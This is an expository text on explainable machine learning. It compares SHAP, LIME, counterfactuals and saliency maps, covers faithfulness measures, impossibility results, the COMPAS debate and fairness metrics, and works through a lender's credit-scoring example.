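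Counterfactuals need comparison values, just as SHAP needs a baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used real data from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a default risk above 23%. When they compared one refused applicant with the average borrower, one explanation was that the loan was $16,122 too large. When they compared the same applicant with similar people whom the model would approve, the loan size was unremarkable, and the only explanation left was an income $32,568 below what they expected for such a person.

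### Dividing credit and predicting a change

Correcting utilization alone would lower the refused applicant's score by 4, more than correcting either of the two features that SHAP ranks highest. SHAP's ranking is not a mistake about the model, because the 4 points arise only from utilization and another feature together, and giving each feature 2 is a sensible way to divide them.

Now suppose the lender instead adds 4 points if the applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. Whichever of the two comes first now gets the 4 points, so each still averages 2, and all four Shapley values are the same as before. But correcting utilization alone would no longer help, because the short history would still add 4 points.

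| Feature | Shapley value under either rule | Fall in score if corrected alone, when the penalty needs both problems | Fall in score if corrected alone, when either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley column adds up to 9.5, as it must, while the other two add up to 13.5 and 5.5. When features interact, the effects of changing them one at a time generally don't add up to the gap, so no single set of numbers can both divide the gap and predict those effects.

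Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing in the Lending Club data. For one refused applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. SHAP, applied to the decision itself and restricted to those two features, gave each a value of 0.5 in both cases.

Dividing the credit for an output among the inputs is therefore a different task from predicting the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Attributions are reasonable for a developer who wants to know which inputs account for an unusual score. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs a prediction of what a change would do, which the lender can get by changing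 her utilization in the application and running the model again. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses this kind of check to measure how necessary a feature is, based on how often changing that feature alone reverses the decision.

Under the original rule, the refused applicant would get the loan if she cleared a delinquency and several inquiries from her record, the two reasons that SHAP ranks highest. But paying down her cards would have been enough.

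## What would it take for a post-hoc explanation to be faithful?

SHAP and a counterfactual search gave the refused applicant different advice, although neither was wrong about the model. Rudin's objection is more basic, because she thinks post-hoc explanations "must be wrong".

### The argument from imperfect match

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin mostly uses "explanation" for a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. Her argument about such explanations has four steps:

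1. If the explanation gave the same output as the black box for every input, it would be the same function in readable form, and the lender could throw the black box away.
2. So if a model really needs a separate explanation, the explanation gives a different output for some inputs.
3. The user cannot tell which inputs those are.
4. So the user cannot trust the explanation in any particular case.

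Rudin points out that an explanation agreeing with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She adds that the user then has no reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

A surrogate model can have a high agreement rate and still be wrong about every case that needs explaining. Suppose a lender's network refuses one applicant in ten, and the refusals are the cases that need explaining. A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with the network on 90% of applicants but is wrong about every refusal.

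The lender can find the mismatches by running the network and the surrogate on the same application and comparing the outputs, but the applicant can't. Even matching outputs would not satisfy Rudin, because two models can give almost the same outputs while using completely different features. Her main example is an analysis of COMPAS, a score courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest.

### Does COMPAS depend on race?

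In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It couldn't see the formula behind them, so it fitted its own. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether COMPAS rated each person medium or high risk instead of low. The inputs were race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

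The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.6. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offence, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher rating, compared with 26% for a Black man with the same record. From this difference, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

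Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the actual COMPAS formula. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up two age terms and several subscales computed from the questionnaire. Only the age terms can lower the score. If the documentation is right, the lowest score at each age should belong to people with no criminal history, and those scores should fall on a straight line. But they fell on a curve, dropping steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly among older ones.

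The researchers subtracted this age effect from every score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the typical error fell from 0.533 without race to 0.524 with it. Across the four methods they tried on the general score, the improvement was between 1.5% and 2.7%. From these results, they hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

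ProPublica's race coefficient may have come out so large because its regression didn't model age correctly. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores, so an error in the age effect can show up in the race coefficient. ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), rather than using a linear term for age as Rudin and colleagues say. Their criticism still applies in a modified form, because the bands treat a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old alike, while the reconstructed age effect falls by about 0.8 points between those ages.

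Rudin and colleagues found that for every model that used race, another fitted almost as well without it, so ProPublica's regression couldn't establish that COMPAS depends on race. Their own reconstruction can't establish that COMPAS ignores race, because it is also an outsider's approximation, and a small average gain in accuracy can hide a modest difference between groups. The reconstruction lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses.

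Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Much of what ProPublica wrote is defensible if it is described that way. ProPublica also found, without having to assume anything about the formula, that COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not.

The COMPAS case is weaker evidence against tools like LIME and SHAP. ProPublica had only the scores of real defendants, whose race and age were correlated. A company that has the model can change one input on a record, keep age fixed, and run the model again, so secrecy caused much of ProPublica's difficulty in separating the effects of race and age. The company can still have the same difficulty if its method compares only real people, as conditional Shapley values do.

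### Maps, local claims and idealizations

Some explanations are simpler than the model but still true of it, just as a road map can omit contour lines and still be right about every road. For example, a refused loan applicant might be told, "You would have got the loan with lower credit utilization." This leaves out three of the applicant's four problems, but it is exactly true of the model.

The reply doesn't work for surrogate models, whose own outputs can be wrong. An accurate explanation may also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the image regions that a network relied on, one explaining why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a flute. The maps look essentially the same. They may identify those regions correctly, but they don't explain why the network would choose either label.

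Defenders of LIME can also accept that its formula is wrong for some inputs but deny that this matters for the case at hand. LIME tries to imitate the model only for inputs close to one applicant's, so the formula's failure for a millionaire is not a serious objection. Will Fleisher defends this focus in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), arguing that people are more likely to make small changes than large ones and so have more use for advice about small ones.

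This is a good answer to the demand that an explanation match the model everywhere, but someone still has to check that it matches nearby. With equal weights, LIME's best formula for the refused applicant was off by 1 even at her own record. The lender can measure and report such errors, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, so that users can tell where the explanation fails. An applicant who sees only a chart of the top features still can't tell, which is the problem Rudin describes.

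In his main reply, Fleisher concedes much more, granting that LIME's formula computes something different from the network and that its outputs sometimes differ too. He denies that these differences make LIME unlikely to provide significant understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. The van der Waals equation corrects for the interactions and is more accurate, but the simpler law is close enough under many conditions, and a student who learns it understands something new about gases.

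Fleisher's other example is more extreme. Vampire bats feed blood to neighbours that failed to feed that night, and biologists explain this with a repeated game between pairs of bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the false assumptions remove other influences so that the long-run benefit of sharing is visible. He thinks LIME misrepresents networks in a similarly useful way. For example, it sets the influence of minor features to zero, so readers know to ignore them.

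Others defend post-hoc explanations on similar grounds. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin by noting that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and looks for a way to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) acknowledges the limits of current methods, including Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but argues that approximations can give justified understanding within bounds.

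The idealization reply shows that an inaccurate explanation can be worth having, but it gives much less support to any particular LIME chart. Physicists know that molecules interact and know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate. A loan applicant looking at a chart has no comparable knowledge of the network. Fleisher accepts that explanation methods need the same kind of support as scientific models and that many current uses may lack it, partly because LIME and SHAP can pick out different features for the same decision. He also holds that when a lender owes an applicant the reason for a refusal, the reason has to be true. He notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter made the same comparison to scientific models in 2019 but drew the opposite conclusion. They doubted that most explanation methods could provide understanding, though they made an exception for counterfactuals.

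### Measuring faithfulness

Most measures of faithfulness involve changing the input and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies it should. Shanklin and colleagues compare three such measures, each using a score s(x) that is higher when the model more strongly supports the output in question. For the refused applicant, s(x) can be her log-odds of default.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to a set of attributions φ. It treats them as a prediction of how much the score will fall when the input changes by some amount I:

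infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two measures in 2020. These apply to a set R of features that the explanation picks out as important:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

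An explanation does well on these measures if its sufficiency value is low, meaning that the chosen features are enough to keep the score up, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning that the score falls a long way without them.

The lender's formula, −7.5 + 4ab + 3d + 2.5q, shows how the measures can conflict when they are used to compare three explanations for the applicant with all four problems. The first gives the fall in her score from correcting each problem alone. The second gives her SHAP values with the usual baseline, a borrower with no problems. The third gives her SHAP values with a different baseline, a borrower whose only problem is high utilization. Removing a feature means changing it from yes to no, infidelity changes one feature at a time, and R is the top two features.

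| Explanation | Values for history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting each problem alone | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilization | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| SHAP, baseline with no problems | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| SHAP, baseline with high utilization | 4, 0, 3, 2.5 | History, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

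Each explanation ranks first on one measure. Delinquency and inquiries alone keep the score at −2, higher than either of the other pairs would, so the usual SHAP values rank first on sufficiency. Removing history and delinquency takes away both the 4 points for the combination and the 3 for delinquency, so the SHAP values with the unusual baseline rank first on comprehensiveness, even though they give utilization no credit.

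Shanklin and colleagues proved that each pair of these measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The model in their proof has four yes-or-no features, and its score never falls when a feature switches on, so the conflict doesn't depend on an erratic model. Of their three explanations, the one with a perfect infidelity score of 0 came last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

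Even a single measure can reverse its ranking of explanations, depending on which features are changed together. If infidelity is computed by changing all four of the applicant's features at once, both sets of SHAP values predict the 9.5-point fall exactly, but the effects of correcting each problem alone add up to 13.5 points, 4 too many.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures capture different quantities, rather than being noisy readings of the same one, because faithfulness is incompletely specified. Researchers broadly agree on what faithfulness means in general, but an explanation such as "delinquency and inquiries" could mean that these two problems are enough to produce a high score, or that the score would fall without them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. To judge whether the explanation is faithful, someone must first decide what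 it claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use should guide those decisions.

This seems right, and it clarifies what Rudin's argument covers. Agreement on every input is a sensible test for a surrogate that the lender wants to use in place of the network, but the wrong one for a statement about what would have reversed one refusal. However, a lender that can choose its measure can also compute several and publish the most flattering, so it should have to commit to a claim before seeing the results.

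Like marginal Shapley values, the measures can depend on the model's output for applicants who could not exist. All eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse use only the model's outputs, so they can't detect an explanation that predicts those outputs correctly but misdescribes how the model calculates them.

### Faithful to the model, true of the world

Scientists often train a network to predict a phenomenon, then explain the network in the hope of learning how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this. Tests of accuracy compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same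 way that the world produces the outcomes.

A 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted some areas that had nothing to do with disease, such as the markers that label the left or right side of the body. These explanations were faithful, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images had come from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

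Testing at new hospitals exposed that problem, but it wouldn't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease at every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for the X-ray might be one. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs make the same predictions on all the available data. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would have to create it by editing an existing image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either way they must already know something about the disease that they didn't learn from the model.

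Even a model that is right about every possible input might work differently from the world, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A scientist with such a model and a faithful explanation of it might be right about the mechanism, but Oh and Jin say she would be lucky. Another scientist with equally good test results could have a model that works in some other way. Researchers can build causal assumptions into the model, but then the knowledge of the mechanism comes from those assumptions. Oh and Jin do think explanations can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means.

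This argument about post-hoc methods applies equally to intrinsically interpretable models. Replacing the X-ray network with a readable model might have made the reliance on the markers easier to notice, but a radiologist would still have needed medical knowledge to recognise that the markers were irrelevant. Similarly, a lender that uses a points formula can truthfully tell an applicant that the formula penalises short credit histories without knowing whether a longer history would make her more likely to repay.

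## How well do post-hoc explanations hold up in proofs and tests?

The refused applicant's SHAP values were a poor guide to what would happen if she fixed one of her problems. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using SHAP or Integrated Gradients attributions to predict the effect of a change can be no better than guessing.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

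φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. In particular, if a model is a sum of curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its curve would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people usually consider advantages.

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution. Suppose the baseline is 0. Model A's output equals x from x = 0 to x = 3, then falls by 1 for each further unit, so it is 2 at x = 4. Model B's output is x/2, which is also 2 at x = 4. Any complete method attributes 2 to the feature in both models. But raising x from 4 to 5 lowers A's output to 1 and raises B's to 2.5. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising x will raise or lower the output.

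Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. An analyst wants to know whether the output rises or falls with some feature in a small neighbourhood of the applicant's value. She has a rule h that takes the attributions and returns the probability that she will answer "falls". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- specificity: her chance of answering "rises" when the output does rise, for whichever such model makes that chance lowest
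- sensitivity: her chance of answering "falls" when the output does fall, again for the least favourable model

An analyst who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule can achieve a higher sum when the attribution method is complete and linear, which is exactly what "no better than random guessing" means.

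The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with bends like model A's, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline does not lie entirely inside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. If a model adds up one curve per feature, then by linearity and completeness, a feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over the baseline. Bending the curve outside the neighbourhood changes that average, and so can produce any attribution, whatever the curve does near the applicant. Every attribution is therefore compatible with both a rising model and a falling one, so the rule has to treat the two alike.

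The theorem doesn't apply if the analyst knows that the model is a straight line, since she can then divide an attribution of 2 by a distance of 4 to get the slope, ½. It also doesn't apply if she cares only about infinitesimal changes, because the gradient at x = 4 gives their effect.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, and a lender might hope that its own network is unlike model A. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested several methods on models trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input, sometimes did better. The theorem doesn't cover these three methods because they aren't complete.

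They propose defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. To see how the output changes as x rises, the analyst runs the model at x = 4.1, 4.5 and 5. One of their examples needs about 20,000 runs, which is little work for a computer. Repeated querying is a post-hoc method, so the theorem is not an argument against studying a finished model from outside.

### Heat maps from scrambled networks

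For photographs, software usually displays attributions as a heat map, or saliency map, of the pixels that mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing these maps by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

They took networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and randomised the parameters one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step they redrew the map and measured how similar it was to the original. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same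 map however many layers they had randomised. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many layers had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began. A person looking at the map could easily have missed that change.

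In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, much as a sensible explanation would. They also showed that an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, so a map can look convincing simply because it traces the object.

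Later work has weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that returned pure noise would get the best possible score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they covered up the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the network's output, guided backpropagation clearly beat both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

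The test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the checks on image and text models and got results closer to the original ones. Every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

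In the largest recent replication, *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks from different random starting parameters, then applied 12 attribution methods to all 90. The networks' mean area under the curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For the randomisation test, they used one network that detects atrial fibrillation.

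| Method | Photographs and other images (2018) | Heart traces (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Correlation falls slowly and stays above zero |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Correlation falls to near zero |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Correlation falls slowly and stays above zero |
| Guided GradCAM | Map hardly changes | Correlation falls to near zero |
| Integrated Gradients | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | Correlation falls to near zero |

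Only guided backpropagation did badly in both studies. The plain gradient passed in 2018 but kept some correlation with the original map in 2026, while Guided GradCAM failed in 2018 but did better in 2026. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published list of passes and failures to choose a method, and Arends and colleagues recommend checks specific to the task.

They also compared the maps from the ten networks trained for each diagnosis. For most methods, maps of the same heart trace had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. These differences don't necessarily reflect a flaw in the methods, because the ten networks may have relied on different parts of the trace. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82. But its maps were also among those that kept some correlation after every layer was randomized, so part of its consistency may come from the heart trace rather than from what the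 networks learned.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another.

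Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to order the features in opposite ways. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. On the tabular data, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions, which fits Rudin's worry about complexity.

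Few practitioners had a good way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. This widely quoted figure comes from the 14 people in a second study who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them had a personal favourite or a similar rule, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. When that study showed its 25 participants conflicting explanations, they chose Kernel SHAP two-thirds of the time it was offered, often because of its theory or its popularity for tabular data. Practitioners who choose this way can also be deliberately deceived, since explanations can be made to look innocuous while a model still discriminates.

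Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and that Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The methods disagreed across those two groups. Arends and colleagues found broadly the same grouping in heart traces. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the output changes near the case, while the other two estimate how much a feature has contributed. For model A at x = 4, the slope is −1 and the contribution is +2, and both are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls this "disagreement without error". Anyone comparing two attributions should check that both used the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature before treating them as conflicting.

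This defence doesn't cover a method that gives different results when the same calculation is repeated. LIME draws its variants at random, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that its attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeats. Repeating the calculation changed LIME's ranking of the features more than grouping applicants' ages into bands did with the random numbers held fixed. SHAP responded 3 to 14 times as strongly as LIME to the age grouping, though part of that gap may come from how the study defined the response. Correlated features cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful, complete and stable across equally accurate models.

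Agreement between methods also doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method to features inside a language model, then intervened on those features to see which ones affected the output. In one part of the model, the methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the effects of the interventions poorly. This makes the solution proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) less attractive. It adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Data scientists would see fewer conflicts, but they would still need to test whether the explanation the methods agreed on was true of the model.

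Benchmarks haven't identified a best method either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks. Most earlier evidence came from convolutional networks, an older design, and the rankings from those did not reliably carry over to transformers, which now dominate the field. GradCAM and a close relative scored highest at locating the object on most networks when the test only required the heatmap's hottest point to fall inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter pixel-level test showed that much of this success came from the box being easy to hit. One common measure of faithfulness barely separated the 13 methods.

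### Inputs that never occur

Marginal Shapley values create impossible applicants, and the model's outputs for them can determine which feature gets the credit. Suppose a lender records the income an applicant states and the income her employer confirms, each as 1 for high or 0 for low, and the two match in every record. The model returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). No applicant has been at (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the training data doesn't determine the model's outputs, u and v, at those points.

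For an applicant at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value of stated income is (1 + u − v)/2, and that of confirmed income is (1 + v − u)/2. Stated income gets all the credit if training happens to leave u at 1 and v at 0, and confirmed income gets it all if those values are swapped. The two models produce the same output for every real applicant, so no test on past records could distinguish them.

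In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025; latest version November 2026) proved a general form of this. When two continuous features are always equal, so that all the data lie on a diagonal line, marginal SHAP values can be uninformative about how the model treats other real cases, even for a class of fairly simple models. The values are informative for those models when the data cover the whole square.

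Conditional Shapley values avoid the impossible applicants and would split the credit equally in the income example for any u and v. But if u is 1 and v is 0, the formula uses only stated income, and an equal split hides that. Someone who cares only about how the lender treats real people may still prefer the conditional version.

Unrealistic inputs also affect tests of explanations. When a researcher covers part of a photograph with a grey square and the output drops, the network may have lost important information, or it may be reacting to a picture unlike those it was trained on. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy of the image to reduce this problem. Arends and colleagues replaced points on the heart trace with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. These choices make the altered inputs more realistic, but a low score can still reflect both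 the alteration and the explanation.

### When explanations are informative

Günther and colleagues also worked out when an explanation supports conclusions about other cases. Before receiving the explanation, a person knows the model's output for her case and perhaps something general about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. Many models fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it also rules out some previously possible pattern of outputs on a random sample of other cases.

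| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with a limited gradient that changes slowly |
| SHAP (marginal) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
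| Counterfactual, the closest possible | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

SHAP fails on deep trees because an applicant's attributions depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can give any outputs to any finite list of other applicants, without changing her attributions, by putting each of them in a separate tiny box. More explanations don't help, because a still deeper tree can match those too.

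The closest counterfactual does better because no smaller change would reverse the decision, so anyone who differs from the applicant by less than that would get the same decision. Commonly used search software finds a nearby counterfactual but can't guarantee that it is the closest. A lender could prove that it is by checking every possibility when the features are a few yes-or-no facts, but not with a large network and continuous features.

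This standard is strict because only what the recipient can rule out with certainty counts. Training may rarely produce trees with such tiny boxes, and an attribution could still indicate that one behaviour is much more likely than another. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They also regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an informative explanation may still be useless in practice.

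They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. "Simple" here does not have to mean readable, so this differs from Rudin's position, although the two sound similar. Suppose an applicant learns that the output rises by 0.5 per unit of some feature at her current value, and the lender guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.1 per unit. Raising the feature by one unit must then raise the output by between 0.45 and 0.55. A network with thousands of parameters could satisfy such a limit, even though nobody could follow its arithmetic. The lender would have to enforce the limit, probably during training, and tell the applicant about it, which ordinary explanation software doesn't do.

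Attributions work best on models that add up one curve per feature. In these models, an applicant's marginal SHAP value for a feature is exactly the height of the feature's curve at her value, minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can jump, she can't infer from that number what would happen at the next value. She would need to see the curve, which a lender with this kind of model can print.

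Some recent methods improve the baseline that an attribution method compares the input against. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) replaces the usual black image in Integrated Gradients with an estimate of the same patient's scan without the disease. Every pixel unaffected by the disease then matches the baseline and gets an attribution of exactly zero. If the healthy scan is only approximately right, the size of its error limits the error in the attributions. The main difficulty is then producing a believable healthy scan.

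*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) builds known causal links between features into the calculation. On synthetic data with known effects, the method matched those effects better than the alternatives did. It used a fraction of the computation that causal Shapley values need and scaled to thousands of genes, but the user has to supply the causal links.

People who want to learn about the world from an attribution do need such additional knowledge. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals for assigning importance to features with no statistical connection to the outcome. For example, a model might estimate the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the total. The box's weight gets a substantial attribution even if it is unrelated to the weight of the contents. That attribution correctly describes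 the model, which needs the box's weight to get the answer, and misleads only someone who takes it as a fact about the contents.

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. An engineer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word and run the model again.

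## What do fairness toolkits correct, and what do they leave unexplained?

A toolkit can measure unfairness using only the model's decisions, the real outcomes and each person's group. A lender can therefore test a neural network for unfairness the same way as a points formula.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the lender tests its network on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. It knows who repaid and checks whom the network would have approved. In group A, 60 people repaid, and the network approves 48 of them, along with 12 of the 40 who didn't repay. In group B, 40 people repaid, and the network approves 20 of them, along with 10 of the 60 who didn't.

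Toolkits offer dozens of metrics, but three come up constantly:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The rates are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. The rates are 48/60, or 80%, and 20/40, or 50%, which is also a gap of 30 points.
- Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people who would repay and also among people who wouldn't. For those who wouldn't, the rates are 12/40, or 30%, and 10/60, or 17%, a gap of 13 points.

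To express equalized odds as one number, researchers often take the larger of its two gaps:

max over y of | P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = y) |

Here Ŷ = 1 means the network approves the applicant, and Y is 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who don't. The lender's result is 30 points.

Choosing a metric is partly a moral decision. Demographic parity doesn't account for fewer people in group B having repaid. That may be right if the difference results from past injustice, but a lender that takes the difference as given will probably prefer equal opportunity.

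### Closing the gap

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for reducing such gaps by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training, the lender can change the data. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes a method called reweighing, which gives each past borrower a weight:

weight = number expected if group and repayment were unrelated / actual number

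Suppose the training data has the same proportions as the 200 borrowers. Each group has 100 people, and half of all borrowers repaid, so if repayment were unrelated to group, each of the four combinations would contain 50 people. Group A has 60 repayers, so each gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Group B has 40, so each gets 50/40, or 1.25. For people who didn't repay, the weights are 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B.

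In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so the network can no longer reduce its error just by learning that group B is riskier. A mistake about a repayer from group B also counts 1.5 times as much as the same mistake about one from group A. But the weights don't guarantee any particular result, so the lender has to retrain the network and count the approvals again.

The lender can make fairness part of the training objective. One way is to penalise the gap between groups as well as prediction error. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the network's output, and adjusts the network so that the second model fails while the network's own predictions stay accurate.

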